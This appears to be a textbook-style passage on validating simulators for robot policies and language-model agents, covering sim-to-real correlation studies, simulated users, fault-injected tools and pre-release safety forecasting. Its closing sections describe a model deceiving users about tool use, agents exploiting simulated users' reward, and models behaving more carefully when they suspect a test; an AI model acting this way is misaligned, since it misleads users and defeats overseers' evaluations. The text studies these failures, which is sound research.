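Researchers also use paired tests for policies trained on recordings of real robots. These policies can be trained without a simulator, but researchers would like to test them in one because real trials are slow and hard to repeat exactly. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER for this purpose. It simulates eight tasks, such as picking up a drinks can, closing a drawer and putting a carrot on a plate, for two types of robot arm. The team compared it with reality in about 1,500 trials.

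The researchers matched the arm's movements by replaying recorded commands in the simulator and adjusting the joints' stiffness and damping until the simulated arm followed nearly the same path as the real one. They matched the camera images by pasting a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and recolouring the objects and the arm.

On three tasks with one of the robots, the average correlation across six policies was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 0.056. A common shortcut, checking how closely a policy's actions match those in recorded demonstrations, gave a correlation of only 0.31. The results for picking up the can show what a high correlation can conceal:

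| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, after 15% of its training | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, at the start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% |

The overall correlation is 0.976, but the simulator ranks the three best policies in reverse order, and the correlation for those three alone is −0.93. The overall correlation is high because the simulator easily separates good policies from poor ones, which is less useful to a developer choosing between good ones. MMRV is only 0.031 because the top three differ by less than seven points on the real robot. With 75 real trials each, much of that difference could be chance.

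The error also varies between policies, from almost nothing for the fully trained RT-1 to 21 points for its earlier version. Here the simulator mostly underestimates success rates, so a developer is more likely to reject a good policy than to approve a bad one. Li and colleagues say they aim to reproduce the relative performance of policies, not their exact success rates.

They also used SIMPLER to predict the effect of changing the robot arm's colour, then tested the prediction on the real robot. In the simulator, Octo-Base's success at picking up the can ranged from 0% to 29% depending on the colour, while RT-1-X was much less sensitive. When the researchers covered the real arm in gift-wrapping paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29% to zero and RT-1-X's from 76% to 52%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with results they already had, because nobody had tuned the simulator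 to trials with a wrapped arm.

Simulation matched reality less closely on other tasks. Octo-Base moved one object next to another in 35% of real trials but 4% of simulated ones. For putting the carrot on the plate, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.58, although a correlation across only three policies means little.

### Scanned scenes and newer policies

SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only with a fixed camera, but many newer policies also use a moving camera on the robot's wrist. In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues solve this by reconstructing the whole scene in three dimensions from a video a few minutes long. Their system, PolaRiS, represents the scene as many small coloured discs, which can be drawn from any angle, and uses a conventional physics engine to compute contact between objects. Building a new test scene usually takes less than 20 minutes of human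 work.

The team compared five vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It ran each policy 20 times in each of six real scenes, for a total of 600 real runs, and did more than 93,000 simulated runs across all its experiments. A run earned partial credit for steps such as reaching or lifting the right object. The average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.83.

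To achieve this, Jain and colleagues first trained each policy briefly on about 350 demonstrations in other simulated scenes. Without this extra training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies accurately. They think small visual differences, such as missing shadows between objects, interfered with the policies. The real robot ran the original policies, so each pair of scores comes from two slightly different versions of a policy. That is acceptable if the extra training only helps the policy interpret simulated images, but the training could also change how the policy acts.

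LIBERO, an older, hand-built benchmark, was much worse at distinguishing good policies from poor ones. After training on LIBERO's own data, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although some did well on the real robot and others did poorly. A test that almost every policy passes cannot distinguish between them, and Habitat had the same problem. PolaRiS did distinguish between the policies, but Jain and colleagues concede that its absolute scores still have a lot of room for improvement. One policy, based on the language model PaliGemma, did much worse in simulation than its real performance would suggest.

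A high correlation in one study may not carry over to another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators, including SIMPLER, using the same five vision-language-action models and up to nine tabletop tasks. Its researchers ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. They changed the scene's appearance, the positions of objects, the wording of the instruction, or the objects themselves, and calculated the correlation separately for each kind of change. These are the averages:

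| Simulator | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's average correlation was 0.92 in its developers' own tests and 0.40 here. The robot, tasks and policies were all different, and the SIMPLER tests left out two of the nine tasks and one kind of change, so the drop can't be attributed to a single cause. But it shows that a correlation depends on the policies and tasks as well as on the simulator.

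The correlations also varied widely around these averages. VLA-Arena's was 0.99 when the researchers reworded the instructions but only 0.24 when they changed the scene's appearance. Developers also use simulators to find out what makes policies fail. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in position. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena changes in position did by far the most harm, so a developer who relied on it would have focused on position instead of unfamiliar objects.

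All these figures are based on few real trials. With five trials per task, a policy had at most 45 real trials for each kind of change. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so chance could reverse the order of two similar policies.

The researchers then gave the policies extra training in REALM, using a few demonstrations of each test task. The average correlation rose from 0.785 to 0.878. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched their real weaknesses less well than with no extra training. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* attributes this to overfitting to the simulated tasks. The researchers chose ten by comparing each version with the real results, so that number, like Kadian's settings, needs to be tested on new policies.

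### World models as test environments

A world model can replace the physics engine in such tests, so developers don't have to build the scene or specify the weight and friction of every object. This kind of paired test provides the evidence that the top level of the admissibility ladder requires.

Jain and colleagues tested their five policies in Ctrl-World, an open-source world model, and asked people to score the generated videos. The videos often became badly unrealistic when the robot handled an object, which made them hard to score. Ctrl-World ranked some clearly worse policies above better ones. MMRV was 0.23, which means that each policy's worst ranking mistake involved, on average, a policy whose real score differed by 23 points.

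This result covers only one world model and comes from a team presenting a competing system. Other groups have also used video models to test policies, including WorldGym and a 2025 study by Google's Gemini Robotics team based on the video model Veo. Jain and colleagues describe the Veo results and those reported by Ctrl-World's own developers as promising but limited to a narrower range of scenes. A world model might well be reliable on a familiar table with familiar objects before it is reliable anywhere else. Developers who use one should therefore run paired tests in scenes like those they care about, particularly scenes where the robot has to push, grasp or lift something.

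### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

Developers can also use paired runs to correct a simulator's estimate. Suppose a policy attempts the same 100 randomly chosen scenes in the simulator and on the robot, succeeding in 80 of the simulated runs and 62 of the real ones. In 10,000 further simulated scenes, it succeeds 82% of the time. The simulated success rate was 18 percentage points too high in the paired scenes, so a corrected estimate of the real success rate is 82 − 18 = 64%.

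A more general version puts a weight β on the simulated results:

R̂ = R̄ + β · (S̄_all − S̄_paired)

Here R̄ is the real success rate in the paired scenes, S̄_paired is the simulated rate in the same scenes, and S̄_all is the rate in the large simulated sample. The formula gives the 64% above when β = 1, and the simulated results have no effect when β = 0.

The benefit depends on whether the policy tends to succeed and fail in the same scenes in simulation as in reality. The correlation between its simulated and real results in the same scene is ρ. If the simulated sample is very large, the best choice of β multiplies the variance of the estimate from real trials alone by 1 − ρ². If the policy succeeded in both simulation and reality in 60 of the 100 scenes, ρ is about 0.54 and the best β is 0.65. The standard error then falls from 4.9 percentage points to 4.1, about as much as it would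 with 40 more real trials.

This correlation differs from the one in the paired studies, which measures whether the simulator ranks policies correctly. A simulator could rank every policy correctly and still have each one fail in different scenes from those where it fails on the real robot. ρ would then be zero, and no number of simulated runs would replace any real trials.

Sim2Val and SureSim both use this idea. Sim2Val chooses the weight that reduces the variance most, a standard technique called control variates. It needs enough paired runs to estimate ρ reliably. SureSim treats the simulated results as predictions and uses the paired runs to correct their bias, an approach called prediction-powered inference. Its confidence interval is valid even with few trials, provided that scores have a known minimum and maximum.

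Neither method assumes that the simulator is accurate. If it is inaccurate, the paired runs show this, and the simulated results add little. Both methods do assume that the paired scenes are drawn at random from the same kinds of scenes as the large simulated sample. If the testers tried only easy scenes on the real robot, the correction would be wrong for the difficult ones. The simulated scenes also have to resemble those the robot will meet in use, which neither method can check.

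### Policies trained after the comparison

After finding a high correlation between simulated and real performance, a developer may want to train a new policy in the same simulator and predict its real performance from its simulated score. This assumes that the simulator's error follows the same pattern for the new policy as for the old ones. Simulation optimisation bias is one reason to doubt this assumption, because training favours policies whose performance the simulator overestimates.

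In the earlier example, the simulator overstates the success rates of all three policies by 40 points. A new policy trained in that simulator reaches 98% there, so the old pattern predicts 58% on the robot. But the policy might have reached 98% by squeezing objects so hard that the simulated fingers sink into them. Li and colleagues met a similar fault and had to change a setting of their physics engine because solid objects passed into each other during grasping. If the new policy never succeeds on the real robot, adding it to the other three changes the correlation from 1 to −0.43, which the developer could not have predicted from the original comparison.

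The studies of robot arms offer little evidence on this question. Their policies learned mainly from recordings of real robots, so they could not learn which behaviors a simulator wrongly rewards. Some were also trained in simulation, but to copy demonstrations rather than to find whatever raises the score. Even so, longer training of this kind reduced the correlation in Jain and colleagues' experiments, and reinforcement learning could reduce it more.

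The policies that Kadian and colleagues tested were trained by reinforcement learning in the simulator, where they learned to exploit sliding. The corrected simulator predicted the real performance of those nine policies fairly well, with a correlation of 0.844. However, none of the nine had been trained with the corrected settings, which switched off both sliding and movement errors. A policy trained that way might have learned to exploit another flaw, but the researchers did not test one.

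The number of policies is another limitation. Jain and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their correlations by repeatedly resampling the runs, which accounts for chance variation in the runs but not for the choice of policies. If five policies are a random sample from a larger group and their correlation is 0.83, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.2 to 0.99 for the correlation in the whole group. A policy trained later in the simulator is also not a random draw from that group.

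Developers therefore need to run each newly trained policy on the robot too. Sim2Val and SureSim can reduce the number of real trials, but only if some of those trials use the new policy. If the developer applied the 18-point correction from the earlier example to a new policy with a simulated success rate of 98%, she would predict a real success rate of 80%, even if the policy could not pick up a single object on the robot.

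## Software agents tested with simulated users, tools and devices

Developers simulate the surroundings of language-model agents for much the same reasons as they do for robots. Suppose the yard manager wants an agent that answers hauliers' messages, books their slots and opens the gate. Before it deals with a real haulier, a developer can test it with a second language model that plays the haulier, a mock booking system, a simulated gate and an invented day's messages. Verification and validation apply to each part:

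| Simulated part | Verification | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| User (the haulier) | Does the simulated haulier follow its instructions, such as giving the booking number only when the agent asks? | Do real hauliers write and react in the same way? |
| Tool (the booking system) | Does the mock system behave as its specification requires? | Does the real system give the same answers, even when it is overloaded? |
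| Device (the gate) | Does the simulated gate open when its rules imply that it should? | Does the real gate open, and as quickly? |
| Requests (the day's messages) | Does the sample have the mix that the developer specified? | Does the same mix arrive after release? |

*UserProxyBench* (2026) is a verification test for simulated users because it measures "contract adherence, not human realism". A simulated customer that reveals information too early or ends the conversation too soon changes the task, even if the agent's score stays the same. Other faults change the score too. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a study of simulated users as training environments, the agent scored zero on a persuasion exercise because Claude Opus refused to play the user.

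### What a camera saw in a smart home

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulator's individual verdicts hold in a real home. They sent the same commands to SimuHome, a public smart-home simulator, and to real lights connected to Home Assistant, a program that controls household devices. They monitored the lights with a camera.

They define two measures. Verdict fidelity is the probability that a test has the same result in the simulator and in reality:

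VF = P(V_real = V_sim)

False clearance risk is the probability that a test fails in reality, given that it passed in the simulator:

FCR = P(V_real = fail | V_sim = pass)

A simulator can have high verdict fidelity even when many of its passes are false clearances. Suppose that, out of 100 tests, 90 fail in both the simulator and reality. The other ten pass in the simulator, but five of them fail in reality. The verdicts match in 95 tests, so verdict fidelity is 95%, but half of the simulator's passes are false clearances.

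The main trials used fixed commands, so an agent's choices could not affect the results. The simulator passed all 240 light trials. On the real lights, the result depended on what counted as success:

| What the test checked | Failures in 240 trials | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| Completion: the change has happened by the time the command returns as finished | 240 | 100% |
| Reported state: the software gives the right state at the moment of the check | 20 | 8.3% |
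| Visible effect: the camera sees the right state at the moment of the check | 42 | 17.5% |
| Settled state: the light is in the right state once it has had time to change | 0 | 0% |

Some checks came only 0.05 seconds after the command. All the visible failures followed commands to switch a light off, with the camera showing the light still on up to a quarter of a second later. Every light ended up in the right state. The simulator was therefore accurate enough for predicting the final state of the lights, but not for testing an agent that checks the room a tenth of a second after a command and acts on what it sees. Zhan and colleagues blame the simulator's treatment of success as a fixed property rather than a process that takes time. This is an error in the model, so verifying the code would not have revealed it.

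Some delays in the real home were much longer. After someone switched on a television by other means, the software kept reporting its old state, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds. An agent relying on that report would have had the wrong information for any command during that time.

The researchers also had to validate the camera. Its images counted as evidence only if they clearly showed whether a light was on or off, which dusk and bright sun sometimes prevented. In those cases the researchers recorded an abstention instead of a pass or a fail. They report the number of abstentions because a tester could otherwise make a simulator look accurate by discarding the difficult trials.

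They then compared the stored results of 160 trials with results from a second simulator, S5-HES. The two simulators agreed on every case that both could evaluate. The S5-HES clock advances in 0.1-second steps, so S5-HES could not evaluate the reported state or visible effect at 0.05 seconds. For the visible effect, SimuHome gave 30 false clearances in 160 cases and S5-HES gave 21 in 120. Requiring both simulators to pass would have lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only by leaving a quarter of the cases undecided. Comparing the simulators could not reveal errors they shared, as with the two yard simulators that both assumed exponential unloading times.

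A live agent that planned its actions and then carried them out produced a similar pattern. In 32 trials, the visible effect failed 12 times, but the settled state never failed. The researchers could not score a second agent in the same way because it took the intended action in only 23 of 32 trials, and a simulated pass can be compared with a real failure only if the agent did the same thing in both.

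False clearances were partly predictable. The researchers used failure rates estimated from earlier trials to forecast failures in a new set-up, where a door sensor switched on a lamp. Their forecasts were better in all eleven sessions than those of a simpler method that ignored the type of test. However, a table of each device's usual delays did better than their forecasts in seven of the last eight sessions, when curtains kept the lighting steady. The verdicts being tested also came from Home Assistant with virtual devices, not from SimuHome.

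These results come mostly from one home and from harmless devices. The researchers chose lights because testing false clearances on a real burner would be unsafe. They repeated the basic test 200 times in total across an office and a second home, and found no false clearances for completion, reported state or settled state. The software at those sites records a change only after the device confirms it. The cameras there could not time changes of less than a second, so the researchers could not test the visible effect. The 17.5% is therefore not an estimate for smart homes in general. Even for the main home, zero settled failures in 240 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, if the trials were independent.

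### Simulated customers and real people

A customer can write anything, unlike a device such as a light, which has only a few states. Many developers test customer-service agents on τ-bench, a set of 165 airline and retail tasks. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent talks to the customer and edits a database, and a program scores the result.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer, keeping the tasks and the agent (GPT-5.2) the same. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, with a highest success rate of 77.8%.

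The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real people. They tended to give all relevant details at once and rarely complained. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49% were polite and 1% were brief, while 15% of people's messages were polite and 29% were brief. A person might write only "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", so the agent has to ask for the rest.

The automatic scoring is also part of the simulation, and it often disagreed with the participants. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored zero, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those with full marks. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a customer may not notice that the agent broke a company rule. But an agent trained on that score would learn to score well, which doesn't always mean satisfying the customer.

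An accurate average can hide large errors on individual tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. Each level was a success rate, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, measured over five runs of each task with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. The simulated average was therefore 50%. With people in the United States as customers, the same agent averaged 45.2%, only 4.8 points lower.

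The researchers also compared the rates level by level. Write Sᵢ for the simulated success rate at level i, Hᵢ for the rate with people, and wᵢ for the share of human conversations at that level. Their calibration error is

ECE = Σ wᵢ · |Hᵢ − Sᵢ|

The error was 15.1 percentage points, on a measure in which overestimates and underestimates cannot cancel. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

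Luck explains part of the first difference. A task with a true success rate of 30% has about a one-in-six chance of failing five runs in a row, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they appeared. Luck is a poor explanation for the 60% group, because the average simulated success rate across all 115 retail tasks was about 68%. New runs of the group's tasks would, if anything, have succeeded more often.

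The error also depended on who the customer was. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly from each other or from those of young Americans.

Simulated customers can also mislead a developer about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. With people, the cause was usually something the customer had misunderstood or left out. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might neglect its ability to notice misunderstandings.

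The participants in both studies were acting out written instructions, and some of their mistakes may have come from misreading them. A customer returning her own shoes would not need instructions. The studies therefore compare two substitutes for real customers, simulated users and human participants, although the participants are probably much closer to real customers.

Making a simulated customer more realistic takes more than telling it to be terse. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to correct the differences they had found between it and people, some features moved closer to people's behaviour, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Training on human behaviour may work better. *OdysSim* (2026) reports that a simulator trained this way scored 93.2 for its reactions to the agent, one of the six components of the same index, compared with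 93.5 for people.

### Training an assistant against a simulated user

Errors in simulated users matter more when an assistant learns from them, because training rewards whatever the simulated users respond well to. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on people. They trained copies of a small language model by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user. Other language models scored each conversation and supplied the reward.

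One simulated user was an ordinary language model instructed to act as a person. For another, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on messages that people had written to ChatGPT. They then asked 283 participants to talk to the assistants and choose between them.

| Comparison | Share of wins with people |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing user, against the original assistant | 50.6% ± 4.2 |
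| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against the original assistant | 58.1% ± 3.8 |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user, against trained with the role-playing user | 57.3% ± 3.8 |

The first assistant earned higher rewards from its own simulated user as training went on, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. In a separate test on recorded requests, adding personalities to the role-playing user helped, though less than fine-tuning did. Using a larger model for the simulated user produced a better assistant when that user was fine-tuned, but made no clear difference when it was role-playing. Fine-tuning helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing. It made no significant difference in mathematics or programming, where the user's manner has little effect on the right answer.

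Testing with a different simulated user gave an early warning. The assistant trained with the role-playing user did much worse with the fine-tuned one, while the other assistant coped with both. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a similar failure in a tool-using agent. The agent's training reward rose as it exploited one simulated user's predictable phrasing, but its performance with other simulated users deteriorated. An agent that passes such a test may still have adapted to something the simulated users share, such as patience.

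Training agents with less forthcoming users does not fully solve the problem either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports one comparison in which the performance of agents trained this way dropped less when the test user said little, but only because they already did worse with a talkative user.

Simulated users can still be useful for training. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that tests with people confirmed the gains of one such system, UserRL. The fine-tuned simulated user in Suh's experiment also helped, even though its training messages were years old and written to earlier models. But there is little evidence from people, and Suh's participants judged a model far smaller than the commercial assistants of 2026.

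### Simulated students

A simulated student has to learn from the tutor as well as talk like a pupil. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 88 studies of language-model tutors in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* Fourteen used simulated students, but only ten measured learning in people, and one tested whether people could apply what they had learned to new material or remember it later. Many of the studies had other aims, so these figures are not a failure rate.

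*StudentSim* (2026) reports that teachers who have tried simulated students find them too attentive, emotionally flat, inconsistent and too sophisticated in their language. Comparisons also show that simulated students differ from real ones in how often they solve problems and what kinds of mistakes they make. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) notes that hardly any earlier work had thoroughly checked how closely simulated students resemble real ones.

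Adak and colleagues list several ways in which a simulated student can make a tutor look better than it is. The language model playing the student may already be able to solve the problem and only imitate confusion. The student and the judge may share a model's preferences, so that the judge rewards explanations that are easy for the simulated student to follow but not for a child. In one experiment they cite, rewarding a tutor for its simulated students' immediate success made it give away more of the solutions.

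The hardest thing to validate in a simulated student is how it responds to a different explanation. StudentSim trains each simulator on one real learner's records and tests it on records held back from training, which shows whether it makes that learner's mistakes. To measure the response to teaching, the paper checks whether the simulator gives the corrected answer after a tutor's guidance. It acknowledges that only controlled studies with real students can show whether the learner would have done the same.

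As with the yard simulator, validity depends on the use. A simulated student might correctly predict which exercises pupils will find hard and still be useless for comparing two ways of explaining them. Studies with real pupils have found that language-model tutors can improve learning, but also that some engaging tutors have no significant short-term advantage over reading.

### Tools with faults added on purpose

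A mock tool usually answers at once and in the right format. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, first released as *When Simulation Lies*, added faults to see how much agents depend on this. They took 199 short tasks, in which an agent must choose a tool and fill in its inputs, and applied 22 kinds of disturbance. These are the average effects on 21 language models:

| What they disturbed | Example | Fall in accuracy |
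|---|---|---|
| The text the agent reads | A typing mistake in the user's request | Under 5 points |
| The choice of tools | A second tool with the same name | Mostly 10–20 points |
| The information for choosing between tools | A costlier tool with a name that suggests it is cheap | About 40 points |
| The tool's response | The first call times out | About 30 points |

Larger models did not reliably lose less accuracy. In one family, misleading names and failed calls each reduced accuracy more in the 32-billion-parameter version than in the 8-billion-parameter version. But most of the 21 models were small, and none was among the leading models of late 2026, so current agents may lose less.

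The researchers then applied domain randomisation by retraining a small model on tasks with the first three kinds of disturbance. Its accuracy rose from 40.4% to 46.3% on disturbed tasks and barely changed on clean ones. The loss from failed calls fell by about 27%, from 31.5 points to 23.1, although the training had included no failed calls. In the 1,194 tests where the first call failed, the retrained model gave up without a second call about 240 times, down from 380. Wrong second calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462.

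The types of disturbance are realistic. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues matched each one to a fault that developers had reported publicly or to a published study. In one report, a program waited indefinitely for a slow tool because nobody had set a time limit. But the tests are artificial in that a language model wrote the typing mistakes, and the first call always failed in the tests of failed calls. If 2% of calls fail in real use, a 30-point fall in accuracy on those calls lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points.

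The recovery rule is also artificial, because an agent gets full credit for trying again with the right tool and inputs, whatever the error was. Retrying is sensible after a time-out, but after a refused login the real service would probably refuse again, and an agent that had learned to persist would waste its calls. The researchers ran no agent in a live service, so the falls in accuracy measure the difference between a clean simulator and a disturbed one, not the sim-to-real gap. They still show which faults are worth looking for in real use.

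### Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

A developer can test a new model on real requests instead of invented ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations from users who had allowed the company to use their data, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model wrote the next reply, and another language model checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about a tool. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast of its rate after release.

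After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model came out. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecasts got the direction of the change right 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they caused trouble before, covered some of the same categories. In those categories, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. The simulation's forecast rates were wrong by a factor of about 1.75 on average.

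For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than a much simpler forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories, and the simulation was more accurate than the simpler forecast in eight of these. Across all 20 categories, it was more accurate in 11. The simulation is useful for spotting changes, but many rates hardly changed.

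The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran the released model again in the simulation, this time on conversations from its own period. Write P for the original forecast, S for this second simulated rate, and R for the real rate. Then

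P/R = (P/S) · (S/R)

The first factor comes from the change in conversations between the two periods. The second comes from differences between the simulated and real surroundings, such as tools that respond differently. The two errors can partly cancel, as with the falling parcel. Most of the largest errors came from the differences in surroundings. If the simulated surroundings had matched the real ones exactly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

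The comparison does not validate the checker, because the same language model graded the replies before and after release. If it always overlooked one kind of deception, that kind would be missing from both rates, and the forecast would still look accurate. A simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million, which has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The method also assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, which may not hold if the new model has new abilities.

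Agents that edit files or send messages are harder to simulate, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. The researchers therefore had a language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When another model had to distinguish the simulated continuation from the real one, it at first mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, after the imitating model received the original session, the matching version of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This is good evidence of realism, but a language model may fail to detect an imitation that still leads an agent to act differently than it would with the real tool.

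### Agents that recognise a test

A test predicts behaviour in use only if the agent behaves similarly in both. A language model may notice that it is in a test and act more carefully. Suppose it gives harmful answers 1% of the time when it takes a conversation for a test and 3% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate is

0.99 · 1% + 0.01 · 3% = 1.02%

If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is

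0.05 · 1% + 0.95 · 3% = 2.9%

In general, write d for the share of tests that the model takes for tests, f for the share of real conversations that it takes for tests, a for the harmful rate when it suspects a test, and b for the rate when it does not. If suspicion is the only thing that differs between tests and use, the test understates the real rate by

(d − f) · (b − a)

The test is therefore accurate if the model behaves the same when it suspects a test, or if it is equally likely to suspect one in tests and in real conversations, even if it can sometimes detect the simulation. Verifying the simulator's code cannot establish either condition, because a mock booking system with no bugs could still contain names and dates that no real company would have.

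Williams and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.2 recognises tests. When they asked it to classify complete conversations, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of those from traditional tests as tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py made many of them obvious. It also labelled 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because the user really was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The rate for conversations from the simulated deployment was much closer to the rate for real ones.

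A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was considering how its overseers would judge it. They found these signs in 62% to 76% of samples from traditional alignment tests, which look for deception or cheating, and in 0.12% of real conversations. The model explicitly stated that it was in an alignment test less often, in 1.2% to 27% of test samples and 0.018% of real conversations. In the simulated deployment, every measure of test recognition was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

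These results estimate d and f for one model, but not a and b. The researchers found that such reasoning influenced the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated deployment, but they did not measure how much more harm the model would have done if it had not suspected a test. Their search also relied on the model writing down its reasoning. Later models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, and a low count would then no longer show that they had failed to notice the test.
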